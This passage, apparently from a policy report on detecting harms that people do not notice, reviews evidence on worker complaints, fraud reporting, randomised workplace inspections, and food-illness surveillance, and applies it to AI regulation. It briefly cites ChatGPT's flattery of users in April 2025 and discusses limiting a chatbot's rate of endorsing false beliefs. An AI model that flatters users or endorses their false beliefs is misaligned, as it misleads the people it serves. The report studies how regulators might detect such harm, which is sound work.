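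By this measure, 91% of the workers had experienced at least one violation in the past year. That includes people who sometimes skipped a break, 19% of whom said they had not needed one, so it is unsurprising that some of them did not complain. But 41% of the workers reported a serious pay violation, such as unpaid overtime. Among workers with any violation, only 22% had complained to anyone, even a colleague. Of those who complained, 2% had gone to a government regulator, or about four in every 1,000 workers with a violation.

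Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, found a similar gap in another survey of retail and food workers. Of the workers surveyed, 38% had experienced a violation. Of those affected, 26.5% complained to someone, usually a manager, and 1.4% told a state or federal agency. Among 10,000 such workers, 3,800 would have experienced a violation and about 53 would have told the government. In an earlier survey of low-wage workers reported by NELP (2015), an American workers' rights organisation, 95.5% of those who complained spoke to their supervisor or employer and 1.2% went to an agency.

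Ignorance of the law accounts for only a small part of this silence. When Schneider and colleagues asked workers why they had not complained, 39% said it would have done no good, 20% did not know how, and 13% did not know that the employer's conduct was illegal. Others feared retaliation, and 53% of the workers who did complain reported some form of it, such as shorter hours or worse tasks. Only 32% agreed that complaining had improved their own conditions. Unions seem to help. Weil and colleagues found that complaint rates to the government were eight times as high in unionised workplaces, although these may differ in other ways too.

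The California researchers recruited workers through Facebook and Instagram ads, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. That would exaggerate how common violations are. But people with a grievance are presumably also more likely to complain, so the true complaint rate could be lower than 22%.

#### Quiet industries

Even when many workers stay silent, complaints can lead a regulator to the industries with the most violations if workers in every industry are about equally likely to report them. David Weil and Amanda Pyles tested this in 2005 by comparing complaint rates with estimated violation rates across American industries. They found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints about wages and those with the most violations (recounted in Fine, Galvin and colleagues, *Wage Theft in a Recession*, 2021). A companion paper, *Exploring the Complaints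 and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, reports that compliance explains "a relatively small percentage" of complaint activity under both wage and safety law. Yet complaints prompted 78% of federal wage inspections in 2004.

Fine and colleagues made the same comparison for San Francisco from 2005 to 2018. They estimated violations by checking wages reported in a national household survey against the legal minimum, then compared the estimates with the complaints the city received. Restaurants and shops had high rates of both. Private households, which employ cleaners and nannies, had one of the highest estimated violation rates but few complaints, as did social assistance and food manufacturing. Construction had many complaints and relatively few violations. The city's enforcement office was experienced and well regarded, so poor handling of complaints is unlikely to explain the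 mismatch.

A regulator can respond by treating a lack of complaints as a reason to investigate. In *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, Weil (2010) advised the Department of Labor to prioritize industries with many vulnerable workers who were unlikely to complain. The department now directs some of its investigations this way, but it needs other evidence of violations, since an industry may also produce few complaints because its employers obey the law.

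#### When workers become afraid to complain

In July 2005, American immigration agents posing as OSHA officials told construction workers at an air force base in North Carolina to attend a safety meeting. When the workers arrived, the agents arrested those who were in the country illegally. Complaints to OSHA from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers then fell substantially, while complaints from other workplaces hardly changed.

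*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) describes this raid and examines whether fear of deportation has the same effect nationally. It compares complaints with serious injuries in each industry and county. On average, places with more injuries one year had more complaints the next, which supports the use of complaints. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries increased while complaints fell.

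To test whether fear was the cause, the researchers used Secure Communities, a programme that made local police share the fingerprints of people they arrested with immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so the researchers could compare complaints before and after a county joined, in industries with many and few Hispanic workers, and set the change against counties that had not yet joined. They estimated that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Neither effect appeared where workers had a union, which could file complaints for them anonymously.

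After the programme began, inspectors also found more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers. Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers took less care once their workers were less likely to complain. If so, complaints prevent some harm as well as revealing it, because employers take more care when they expect someone to complain.

### Which fraud victims complain

As with pooled reports about an AI system, one area may send more complaints than another because it has more victims or because its victims are more likely to complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, separated these explanations using nine American law enforcement cases. In each, the authorities had the company's customer records, which listed its victims whether or not they had complained. Raval matched victims and complainants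 to their postal areas and calculated complaints per victim. If a company had only targeted Black neighbourhoods, victims and complaints would both have risen there and the ratio would have stayed the same. A lower ratio means that victims were less likely to complain.

After Raval accounted for differences in income, education, age and other characteristics, the ratio was 61% lower in an area where all the residents were Black than in one where none were. It was 43% lower for the same comparison with Hispanic residents. The pattern was fairly consistent across the nine cases, but statistically significant in only six for Black areas and five for Hispanic areas. The data are by neighbourhood, so they cannot show which residents did not complain.

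Raval found the gap both in frauds that cost each victim about $30 to $110 and in frauds that cost more than $2,000, which a victim could hardly overlook. This suggests that the gap is not fully explained by people in these areas being less likely to realise that a company had cheated them. Raval found some evidence that lower trust in society was responsible, but this explanation is much less certain than the gap.

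Dai and colleagues' test for pooled reports about AI systems looks for groups that send more than their share, and it needs an upper limit on how much a group over-reports. Raval's data show that under-reporting can be just as big a problem. Raval calculated that complaints from a typical majority-Black area should count about twice as much as those from the median area if complaints are to reflect the number of victims. A group that reports only half as readily as everyone else could suffer twice the average rate of harm and still send no more than its share of reports, so the test would not flag it.

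An administrator could correct for this by giving more weight to complaints from groups that under-report. When Raval did so with American fraud complaints from 2015, the estimated fraud rate in entirely Black areas was about 3.5 times the rate in areas with no Black residents. The unweighted complaint rate was only 30% to 40% higher. But these weights came from lists of victims, and nobody has such a list for an untraceable harm.

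#### Small losses and few complaints

Victims with small losses rarely complained. In the five cases where people lost about $30 to $110 each, there were 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the four cases with larger losses, there were 28 to 144. Ideal Financial, a company in the first group, bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged their accounts without providing any service. It had about two million victims and drew 1,403 complaints. Raval suggests that some victims may never have checked their bank statements.

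Complaint rates for fraud in general are probably even lower. Raval included only cases that the authorities had pursued and that had at least 150 complaints, so the study could not have included a fraud that nobody reported.

Still, 1,403 complaints about one company are more than enough to start an investigation. A regulator can find a very large fraud even if fewer than one victim in 1,000 complains, as long as those who do can name the company and say what it did.

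### Blaming the wrong restaurant

People with food poisoning usually know they are ill, but they may not know which meal caused it. In *Machine-learned epidemiology*, Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018) tested FINDER, a system that looks for unsafe restaurants without asking anyone which meal made them ill. Some of the researchers worked at Google, which supplied the data.

FINDER uses machine learning to identify Google searches that suggest food poisoning. It then checks which restaurants the searchers had visited, using location histories they had agreed to share. For each restaurant, it calculates the share of visitors who later made such searches. Health departments in Las Vegas and Chicago received a list of suspect restaurants every morning in 2016 and early 2017. They sent inspectors, who did not know whether FINDER or the usual system had prompted a visit.

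| Reason for inspection | Cities | Inspections | Share of restaurants unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINDER | Chicago | 71 | 52.1% |
| Complaint | Chicago | 1,291 | 39.4% |
| FINDER | Both | 132 | 52.3% |
| Routine | Both | 9,495 | 22.7% |

"Unsafe" here means that inspectors found a serious violation of the health code, whether or not it had made anyone ill. FINDER did better than complaints in Chicago even though the city already searched Twitter for reports of food poisoning. But the size of the advantage is very uncertain because there were only 71 inspections. After adjusting for restaurant type, the odds of being unsafe were an estimated 68% higher for FINDER's restaurants than for those identified through complaints, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 171%.

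The comparison also favours FINDER because the researchers referred only the restaurants with the strongest signals to inspectors, while the complaint inspections included weak complaints as well as strong ones. Inspectors might have done equally well by following up only the 71 most convincing complaints. Because complaints were far more numerous than FINDER's referrals, they led Chicago's inspectors to 508 unsafe restaurants, compared with 37 for FINDER. Sadilek and colleagues recommend using FINDER alongside existing inspections.

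One reason complaints name the wrong restaurant is that people tend to blame the last one they visited. By FINDER's estimate, 38% of the illnesses it linked to a restaurant came from a visit before the most recent one. No laboratory confirmed these links, so the figure depends on how accurately the model inferred which restaurant made people ill. The general point is still plausible, because one diner has only a few meals to go on, while FINDER can compare thousands of visitors and identify a restaurant that the ill ones have in common.

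Even so, inspections prompted by complaints did much better than routine ones, at 39.4% against 22.7%. Part of that gap may come from the mix of restaurants and cities, since the routine figure includes Las Vegas. Among restaurants that the cities classed as high-risk, the gap was smaller, at 39.4% against 32.2%. A diner who misjudges what caused an illness may still be right that the kitchen is dirty.

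### Complaints about harms that people cannot notice

All these victims had some clue that they had been harmed. A worker knows whether a break was paid, a customer can find an unexplained charge on a bank statement, and a diner notices a stomach ache. The hospital patient in the worked example has no comparable clue, so complaints should be an even poorer guide to unnoticed harm.

If the patients complained as often as victims of small frauds, which is a generous assumption, the 20,000 people whose hospital stays the system caused would send between 7 and 146 complaints. The other 100,000 patients would have just as much reason to suspect the system, so they would send between 35 and 730. A regulator might notice the total, but most of the complaints would be mistaken.

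Complaining about AI is easier in some ways than complaining about a workplace. Someone who reports a chatbot does not risk losing shifts, and can often do it with a tap on the screen. Complaints may therefore work better for AI faults that users can see, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, than they do in workplaces. Workers whose employer uses AI to manage them do not have this advantage, nor do applicants who worry about seeming difficult.

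Inspections prompted by complaints are also unlikely to succeed as often with AI systems. An inspector can look at a machine with a missing guard, but an official who receives one patient's letter about an AI system has nothing similar to inspect.

Regulators could learn more from complaints by using them to choose which systems to examine, without trying to settle whether each complaint is justified. A complaint from one rejected applicant, for example, could prompt a check of how the hiring tool had treated everyone who applied. Even if that applicant was unqualified, the check could reveal a disparity. This would not help with systems that nobody complains about. To find those, a regulator would need data like San Francisco's wage estimates, which came from a survey that did not depend on complaints.

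Companies also have less reason to prevent a harm that nobody will report. Injuries rose when Hispanic workers became more afraid to complain, even though they could still see the hazards. An AI company has even less reason to prevent a harm its users cannot see, unless it expects someone else to look for it.

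## Does inspecting without a complaint reduce harm?

Inspectors who arrive without a complaint often find problems, but fixing a problem reduces harm only if it would have hurt someone. To learn whether inspections reduce harm, researchers have to compare injuries or illnesses after an inspection with what would have happened without one. The best studies of this kind concern workplace injuries. Occupational disease is closer to the aggregate harms that AI might cause, but the evidence on it is weaker.

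### Why random assignment matters

OSHA has long sent many of its inspectors to workplaces with bad injury records, and these workplaces tend to improve whether or not an inspector comes. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied a programme that began in 1999 and targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces above the cutoff averaged 19.1 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only those that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Four years later they averaged 9.5. OSHA had carried out planned inspections at only 30% of them, so inspections are unlikely to explain most of the fall.

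Injury rates were also falling in other workplaces, but much more slowly. A workplace gets onto a list of the worst partly through bad luck, so its injury rate tends to fall afterward even without an inspection. Anyone who compared the inspected workplaces before and after would credit the inspectors with this fall. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look less effective than they are, because inspectors go to the more dangerous workplaces.

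A lottery avoids both problems. If chance decides which of two equally dangerous workplaces an inspector visits, both should recover from their bad luck to the same extent. Any gap between large groups of inspected and uninspected workplaces is then due either to the inspections or to chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a gap chance is likely to produce.

### Inspections chosen by lot

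From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Levine told Congress there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

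The researchers counted workers' compensation claims, not the injuries in the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so injuries can appear to rise after an inspection because more of them are recorded.

The regulator selected employers for inspection at random, but the researchers did not know which other employers were on its list. They therefore chose the comparison group themselves, matching employers by industry, region and size. For this reason, a Department of Labor review classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

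*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with workplaces on the same lists that were not chosen. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so a computer program randomly picked as many as they could manage. Each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off work for at least a day) over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

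The raw result of the lottery is smaller. Workplaces that the program selected had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than those it passed over, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 6.6%. But after four years, inspectors had visited only 78% of the selected workplaces and had also visited 28% of the rest, according to the study's online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. An inspection must therefore have had a larger effect than selection did, though how much larger depends on the method used to adjust for this.

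Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports a weaker result from the analysis the researchers specified in advance. That analysis found 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection over four years, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The figure is conservative because it isn't adjusted for the inspections in the comparison group.

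Employers reported these injuries themselves, so some might have started hiding injuries after an inspection. Li and Singleton found little sign of this in the same programme. When OSHA inspected workplaces again within a year, it cited only about 0.3% of them for bad record-keeping, and the share was nearly the same above and below the cutoff.

### Workplaces near the cutoff

Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff with those just below it, instead of using the lottery. The workplaces just below were almost equally dangerous but much less likely to be inspected. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. In the first calendar year after the inspection period, the case rate was roughly 0.4 per 100 workers lower just above the cutoff than just below it. If the extra inspections caused the whole gap, each one reduced the rate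 by about 1.8 cases per 100 workers (0.4 ÷ 0.227), or around 20%.

The estimates for later years show no measurable effect, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. The improvement was clearest in manufacturing, where many hazards, such as a missing machine guard, are visible and covered by a specific rule. It was less evident in health services. In the 2007 data alone, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

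Johnson and colleagues made a similar comparison and estimated an effect of about 22%, more than twice their main estimate of 9%. They note that the higher estimate covers only workplaces near the cutoff and only the first year. If most of the benefit comes early, the two estimates are compatible. But Levine's evidence from California suggests that the benefit lasts, so it remains unclear how often an inspector would need to return.

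### The threat of an inspection

Fear of inspection could also make employers more careful before anyone visits. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect among workplaces on OSHA's lists that had not been inspected because local offices lacked the staff. Those just above a cutoff had faced a much higher risk of inspection than those just below, but they had no fewer injuries the following year. A related study by the same researchers found no statistically significant effect of an inspection on nearby workplaces in the same industry, according to the Department of Labor's summary, *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*.

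A model in Watson (2025), *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, helps to explain why. Suppose that removing a hazard would cost an employer N more than it would save by preventing injuries. With probability p, an inspector will come, order the repair and impose a fine F. An employer who acts now pays N, while one who waits can expect to pay p(N + F). Acting now is cheaper only if

N < F × p ÷ (1 − p)

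Watson puts the average fine at roughly $5,000. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). If the chance of inspection is 1%, the expected fine is only about $50. An employer who cares only about money would leave any hazard with a net cost of fixing above that amount until the inspector arrived.

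Workplaces on OSHA's lists were much more likely to be inspected, but they may not have known it, because OSHA told them they were listed only when an inspector arrived. OSHA also wrote to employers with high injury rates to tell them so, and Li and Singleton found no measurable improvement from the letters. But the letters carried no clear penalty, so a threat that employers understood might still reduce injuries. Grittner and Johnson found that injuries rose when Hispanic workers became afraid to complain, which suggests that employers respond to a risk of enforcement that they can see.

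### Choosing where to inspect

Johnson and colleagues also used the lottery to test other ways of choosing workplaces. They trained machine-learning models on half of the workplaces in the lottery, used them to rank the other half, and measured how much inspections had helped the workplaces that ranked highest. They repeated this with 250 random splits. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the models predicted the largest reductions. It would have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries, which are easier to predict than reductions. They estimate that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over ten years without increasing the inspection budget.

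This approach depends on a record of past injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate overlooks employers who expose workers to conditions that "have not yet caused grave harm". Some of those conditions cause cancer decades later.

### Limits for hazards that nobody feels

Occupational disease is the closest parallel to aggregate harm from AI. A worker cannot feel a raised risk of cancer, and a doctor who diagnoses the cancer usually cannot tell whether the job caused it. Injury records are little help because they are incomplete. Michaels, a former head of OSHA, cites an official estimate that the national survey captures only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries, and illnesses are even harder to count.

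Regulators therefore measure the cause and set exposure limits. "Exposure" here means how much of a substance reaches a worker, though elsewhere in this subject it means how many people a system reaches. To measure exposure to a solvent, the worker wears a small pump that draws air from near the mouth through a tube of charcoal, and a laboratory measures how much solvent the charcoal has caught. For dust, the pump uses a filter that the laboratory weighs or analyses. For lead, doctors also test workers' blood. Under many of OSHA's rules, employers must do the measuring, and inspectors can check with their own samples.

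Most limits apply to the average over an eight-hour shift:

average = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + …) ÷ 8

C is the concentration during a task and T is the number of hours the task takes. Someone who strips paint for three hours at 50 parts per million (ppm) of solvent and does other work for five hours at 6 ppm has an average exposure of (150 + 30) ÷ 8 = 22.5 ppm. An inspector can compare this average with the limit the same week, without finding anyone who is ill.

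#### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers. In 1971, OSHA adopted an existing industry limit of 500 ppm, meant to prevent immediate effects such as dizziness. In 1985, the US National Toxicology Program reported a two-year study in which mice breathed the solvent for six hours a day, five days a week. Among females, 3 of 50 in clean air had lung tumours, compared with 30 of 48 at 2,000 ppm and 41 of 48 at 4,000 ppm.

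The United Auto Workers union petitioned OSHA for an emergency limit that summer. OSHA began work on an ordinary rule in 1986, proposed one in 1991 and issued it in January 1997, cutting the limit to 25 ppm. Much of the argument was over whether people process the solvent as mice do. OSHA estimated that 45 years of work at 500 ppm would cause about 126 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with three to four at 25 ppm.

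This counts as action without waiting for victims, since the main evidence came from mice. But the new limit took twelve years, and the old one stayed in force during that time. The new limit did not remove the risk, partly because the law requires OSHA's limits to be feasible for industry. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of methylene chloride and set a limit of 2 ppm for many of the workplaces still allowed to use it.

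It is hard to say how many people the 1997 limit has saved. Watson cites OSHA's estimate that full compliance would save 34 lives a year. Nobody could confirm this model prediction from national statistics, because about 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. Inspectors can check that the air contains less solvent, but the health benefit depends on the estimated link between dose and cancer being roughly right.

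Compliance also depends on how much the remedy costs. Watson compares methylene chloride with lead on construction sites. Employers can usually protect workers from lead by laundering contaminated clothes, but to control methylene chloride they need monitoring as well as ventilation and breathing equipment, which costs roughly $4,000 to $9,000 a unit. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride, as one would expect if a regulator needs larger fines to make employers pay for more expensive remedies.

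### Linking scattered cases of food poisoning

In 1993, hamburgers from a fast-food chain infected more than 700 people in the western United States with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four of them died. It took 39 days to link the cases, according to Krisberg (2016). A doctor who sees one patient with bloody diarrhoea cannot know that hundreds of others have the same infection from the same supplier.

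The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, built PulseNet in response. It began in 1996 with ten laboratories and had 46 state laboratories by 2001 (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001, *PulseNet*). When a patient's sample contains one of the bacteria PulseNet covers, a laboratory makes a DNA fingerprint of the strain and uploads it. Database managers look for more matching fingerprints than they would expect by chance. If they find a cluster, investigators ask the patients what they ate and try to trace a shared ingredient to its source.

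CDC's *PulseNet* describes two clusters of listeria infections that appeared in November 2014 among 35 people in 12 states, seven of whom died. Interviews led investigators to caramel apples, which nobody had known could carry listeria. PulseNet needs people to see a doctor and give a sample, but none of these patients had to suspect an apple or know that anyone else was ill.

#### How much illness PulseNet prevents

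States joined PulseNet at different times and used it to different degrees. In *A Network for Foodborne Disease Surveillance*, Scharff, Besser and colleagues used this variation to estimate PulseNet's effect from 1994 to 2009. States that uploaded more fingerprints later reported fewer illnesses. The researchers estimated that PulseNet prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year and saves $507 million in medical costs and lost productivity, at a cost to public agencies of $7.3 million, or about $69 saved for every dollar spent.

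Most of PulseNet's estimated benefit comes from companies preventing contamination. In Ohio State University's report *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*, Scharff suggests that companies take more care because PulseNet makes investigators more likely to trace an outbreak to them. Faster recalls were separately estimated to prevent about 17,000 salmonella infections and 2,800 *E. coli* infections a year, a benefit worth $37 million.

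The larger estimate is open to doubt. States did not join at random, and a state that invested in its laboratory might also have hired more restaurant inspectors. The proposed explanation also doesn't fit well with a comparison between states. A company that sells lettuce nationwide cannot easily make it safer only in the states that upload the most fingerprints. If PulseNet scared national companies into improving, illness should have fallen everywhere, and the comparison would miss that benefit. The differences between states would then have to come from local producers, local investigators or something unrelated to PulseNet.

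The CDC also paid for the study, and several of its authors worked there. The study's estimate of net benefit leaves out what companies spent on making food safer, which inflates the estimate, and the value of lives saved, which reduces it.

*An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* (Brown, Allard and colleagues, 2021), the FDA's more recent evaluation, found a much smaller effect. Every 1,000 extra genomes in the national database were associated with about six fewer illnesses a year for each type of bacterium. At that rate, 100,000 genomes would prevent about 600 illnesses a year for each type. The two results are not directly comparable, because the FDA study looked at illnesses in outbreaks the agency had responded to, and most food poisoning is never linked to a known outbreak. But the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the 276,000 figure.

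Even without that figure, PulseNet's benefits would exceed its cost. Faster recalls alone would be worth $37 million, about five times the $7.3 million cost. A later article, also called *PulseNet*, puts the running cost at $10 million to $15 million a year, but $37 million would still be more than twice that.

### FoodNet and the cyclospora outbreak

PulseNet looks for clusters, and a separate system, FoodNet, measures how common infections are. FoodNet covers about 15% of Americans, in all or part of ten states. Its staff audit laboratories to make sure every diagnosed case is counted, and survey the public to estimate how many people fall ill without a diagnosis. This active surveillance typically costs less than $7 million a year, according to *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*.

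In July 2025, the CDC cut the number of pathogens that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, salmonella and a group of dangerous *E. coli* strains. CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reports that the government said other systems tracked the remaining six, while internal talking points suggested funding was the reason for the cut. Maryland and Minnesota said they would continue to track all eight, but Colorado said it might have to cut back.

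Cyclospora, a parasite that causes weeks of diarrhoea, was among the six. In summer 2026, the United States had its largest recorded Cyclospora outbreak. By 28 August, contaminated iceberg lettuce had made more than 11,000 people ill in 20 states, and two had died (Food Safety Magazine, 2026). By early September, the country had almost 20,000 confirmed cases from all sources (Beach, 2026, *CDC reporting almost 20,000 confirmed patients in Cyclospora outbreak*). The CDC declared the lettuce outbreak over on 11 September (Lotz, 2026, *CDC declares cyclospora outbreak over*).

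Most of the experts FactCheck.org consulted for *Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak* (2026) thought the FoodNet cut had little direct effect, though several Democratic politicians had blamed it. FoodNet had no sites in the Midwestern states at the centre of the outbreak, and it is meant to follow trends. States find outbreaks through a different system, in which doctors and laboratories report cases, and that system had not changed. A few experts disagreed. Barbara Kowalcyk, a food safety researcher, did not think FoodNet would have played a direct role, but said that if the outbreak had happened at a site with active surveillance, "maybe" the staff there would have noticed it sooner.

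The size of this outbreak was obvious without FoodNet. Michigan normally records 40 to 50 cases a year but had 8,176 by 24 July. A subtler increase is much harder to interpret. Cyclospora cases had been rising for years before 2026, and newer, easier-to-use tests probably account for some of the rise. Kowalcyk said FoodNet could have helped separate the effect of better testing from a real increase in infections. The cut therefore weakened the kind of surveillance that would matter most for an aggregate harm like the one in the worked example, where nobody sees an emergency.

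PulseNet was of limited use too, because laboratories cannot grow the parasite and it is harder to match genetically than most bacteria. The network may also become less useful for bacteria, because newer tests identify an infection directly from a stool sample without growing them. These tests are quicker and cheaper for the patient, but they don't produce the cultured bacteria that laboratories need for fingerprinting. The CDC has warned that many outbreaks could go undetected as a result unless laboratories find another way to supply the data.

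### Bank examinations

Bank regulators examine large banks regularly, whether or not customers complain. Examiners can read internal policies, sample loan files and compare how a bank treated different groups of applicants, none of which a customer can do. These examinations are the nearest equivalent in consumer protection to routine inspections of an AI company's data by a regulator.

There is little good evidence on how much examinations help consumers. Consumer protection appears to have nothing like OSHA's lottery, and regulators examine every large bank, so there is no unexamined group to compare them with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and other agencies examine the smaller ones. Comparing banks on either side of that threshold, much as Li and Singleton compared workplaces, would therefore measure the effect of changing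 examiners rather than the effect of being examined.

Some banks would have corrected their mistakes without an examination, so adding up the refunds that examiners obtain would not settle whether examinations reduce harm. Comparing examinations with cases that began with complaints would not settle it either, because customers complain about problems they can see, while examiners also look for problems customers can't see. The two methods would therefore differ in what they found even if they were equally effective.

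The Wells Fargo scandal shows that an examination can fail even when examiners have access and complaints. The bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, had examiners based there. The office's own review in 2017 found that the examiners had known since early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming sales targets and had not followed them up properly. Federal regulators fined the bank in 2016, after a newspaper investigation and a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles. One scandal cannot show how well examinations work on average, but this one suggests that access achieves little unless examiners are willing to pursue what they find.

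### What inspection costs and how easily governments cut it

A workplace inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 on average, according to Arnold Ventures. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury cost society about $42,000 in 2005. Even on the cautious estimate that an inspection prevents 0.8 injuries, it would avoid about $33,000 of harm, about ten times its cost to OSHA.

Employers bear the cost of repairs. The California study found no significant effect on jobs, payroll or sales, but it could have missed one, because its confidence interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. Watson compared plants that OSHA inspected and fined with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Employment rose by about 5% at plants with low fines, possibly because the repairs paid for themselves. At plants with fines above $100 per worker, employment fell by about 1%, and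 the chance of closure rose by 70% from a low base. OSHA did not assign fines at random, so some of the heavily fined plants may already have been in trouble.

Few people will defend the budget for these inspections, because those whom an inspection kept from falling ill don't know it, so governments can cut it with little immediate protest. In 2025, the Trump administration cut the CDC's grants, which support many state food safety programmes, by 40%, according to OPB's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026). Kentucky's Cabinet for Health and Family Services said that its food safety staff was down by 30% to 50%. Earlier in 2026, Congress also ended two projects that made up nearly all of the Department of Agriculture's research on cyclospora, according to Food Safety Magazine. Funding from fees on the inspected companies would be harder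 to cut. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already pays for its examinations this way, although the Wells Fargo case shows that secure funding does not guarantee a determined examiner.

### Which results carry over to AI

The workplace trials are the strongest evidence that inspecting without a complaint can reduce harm, but they mostly concern hazards that an inspector can recognise and an employer knows how to fix. A hiring tool that rejects too many women is somewhat similar, because an auditor can compute the disparity and the vendor can change the tool. The comparison is much weaker for a companion app that may be making people lonely, because nobody yet knows which feature to remove.

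The trials also suggest that most of the benefit stays in the inspected workplace. OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, so this severely limits what it can achieve. This limit matters less for general-purpose AI, because a few companies serve most users and correcting one model can help hundreds of millions of people. A regulator would face a problem closer to OSHA's with AI that thousands of employers or hospitals run in their own ways.

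Exposure limits let regulators act on harms that take years to appear. A regulator could measure how often a chatbot endorses users' false beliefs and set a maximum rate, without waiting to identify anyone it had misled. But OSHA could justify its 25 ppm limit because it had an estimate of how cancer risk changes with dose, and nobody has a comparable estimate for flattery. Companies could produce one with randomised holdbacks, which would give similar groups of users different amounts of flattery. They would have to test reductions, because deliberately increasing a suspected harm would be hard to defend.

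PulseNet's results are least applicable to harm that can't be traced to its source. Investigators can match a strain of salmonella in a patient to one in a food factory, but nothing about a heart attack or a lost friendship identifies the software that contributed to it. Matching could still help with repeated errors that leave a record, such as the same wrong medicine dose in notes from many hospitals. FoodNet is the better model for detecting a small rise in a common problem, because it counts cases the same way every year and so gives researchers a base rate.

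An AI regulator could also avoid the gap in evidence on bank examinations. If it can inspect only 200 of 2,000 employers that use hiring software, it could choose some of the 200 by lottery from the start, record how each group of applicants fares at all 2,000, and publish a comparison of the employers picked by lottery with those not inspected. OSHA started its lottery to allocate scarce inspectors, and outside researchers later used it as an experiment.

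## When is a statistical signal enough to act on?

A regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints will sometimes see harm where there is none. Acting on every suspicious figure will make companies change or withdraw harmless systems that people find useful, but a regulator that waits for proof that a system hurt a particular person will never act on an untraceable harm. The amount of evidence it needs depends largely on what it wants to do, since asking a company for data can do much less damage than banning its product.

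### False alarms

Suppose a regulator compares users of an AI system with non-users on 1,000 outcomes, from broken wrists to missed rent payments, and the system affects none of them. At the 5% significance level, about 50 outcomes will differ significantly by chance. Roughly half of these will look like benefits, which leaves about 25 apparent harms.

Now suppose the system worsens 10 of the 1,000 outcomes, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting each one. The regulator will find about 8 real harms and about 25 false ones, so only about one in four apparent harms is real.

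The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each outcome then has to reach the 0.005% level, which keeps the chance of any false signal among all 1,000 at or below 5%. But a gap now has to be 4.06 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With 43,000 users and 43,000 non-users, the chance of detecting the extra hospital stays in the worked example falls from 80% to about 10%. If the other real harms are equally hard to detect, the regulator can expect to find about one of the ten. Getting back to 80% would take about 130,000 people in each group.

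The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the share of reported signals that are false. For each outcome, the regulator calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system has no effect, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If it can tolerate one false signal in five, it sets a limit of 0.02% for the smallest p-value, 0.04% for the second, and so on. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports the outcome it belongs to, along with all those before it. In the example, this would catch roughly three of the ten real harms.

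If the regulator has time, it can do better by retesting the 33 apparent harms on new people. With another 43,000 in each group, about six of the eight real harms would pass again, along with fewer than one of the 25 false ones on average. The second study should use a different design if possible, because confounding that biased the first study could also bias an identical one.

### Two vaccine signals

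In 2005, American health agencies warned of five reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in teenagers who had recently received Menactra, a new meningitis vaccine. The agencies kept recommending the vaccine but advised caution for people with a history of the disease. Large studies found no increase in risk, and in 2010 the government's vaccine advisers dropped the precaution. Settling the question took about five years, partly because the disease affects only one or two people in 100,000 each year.

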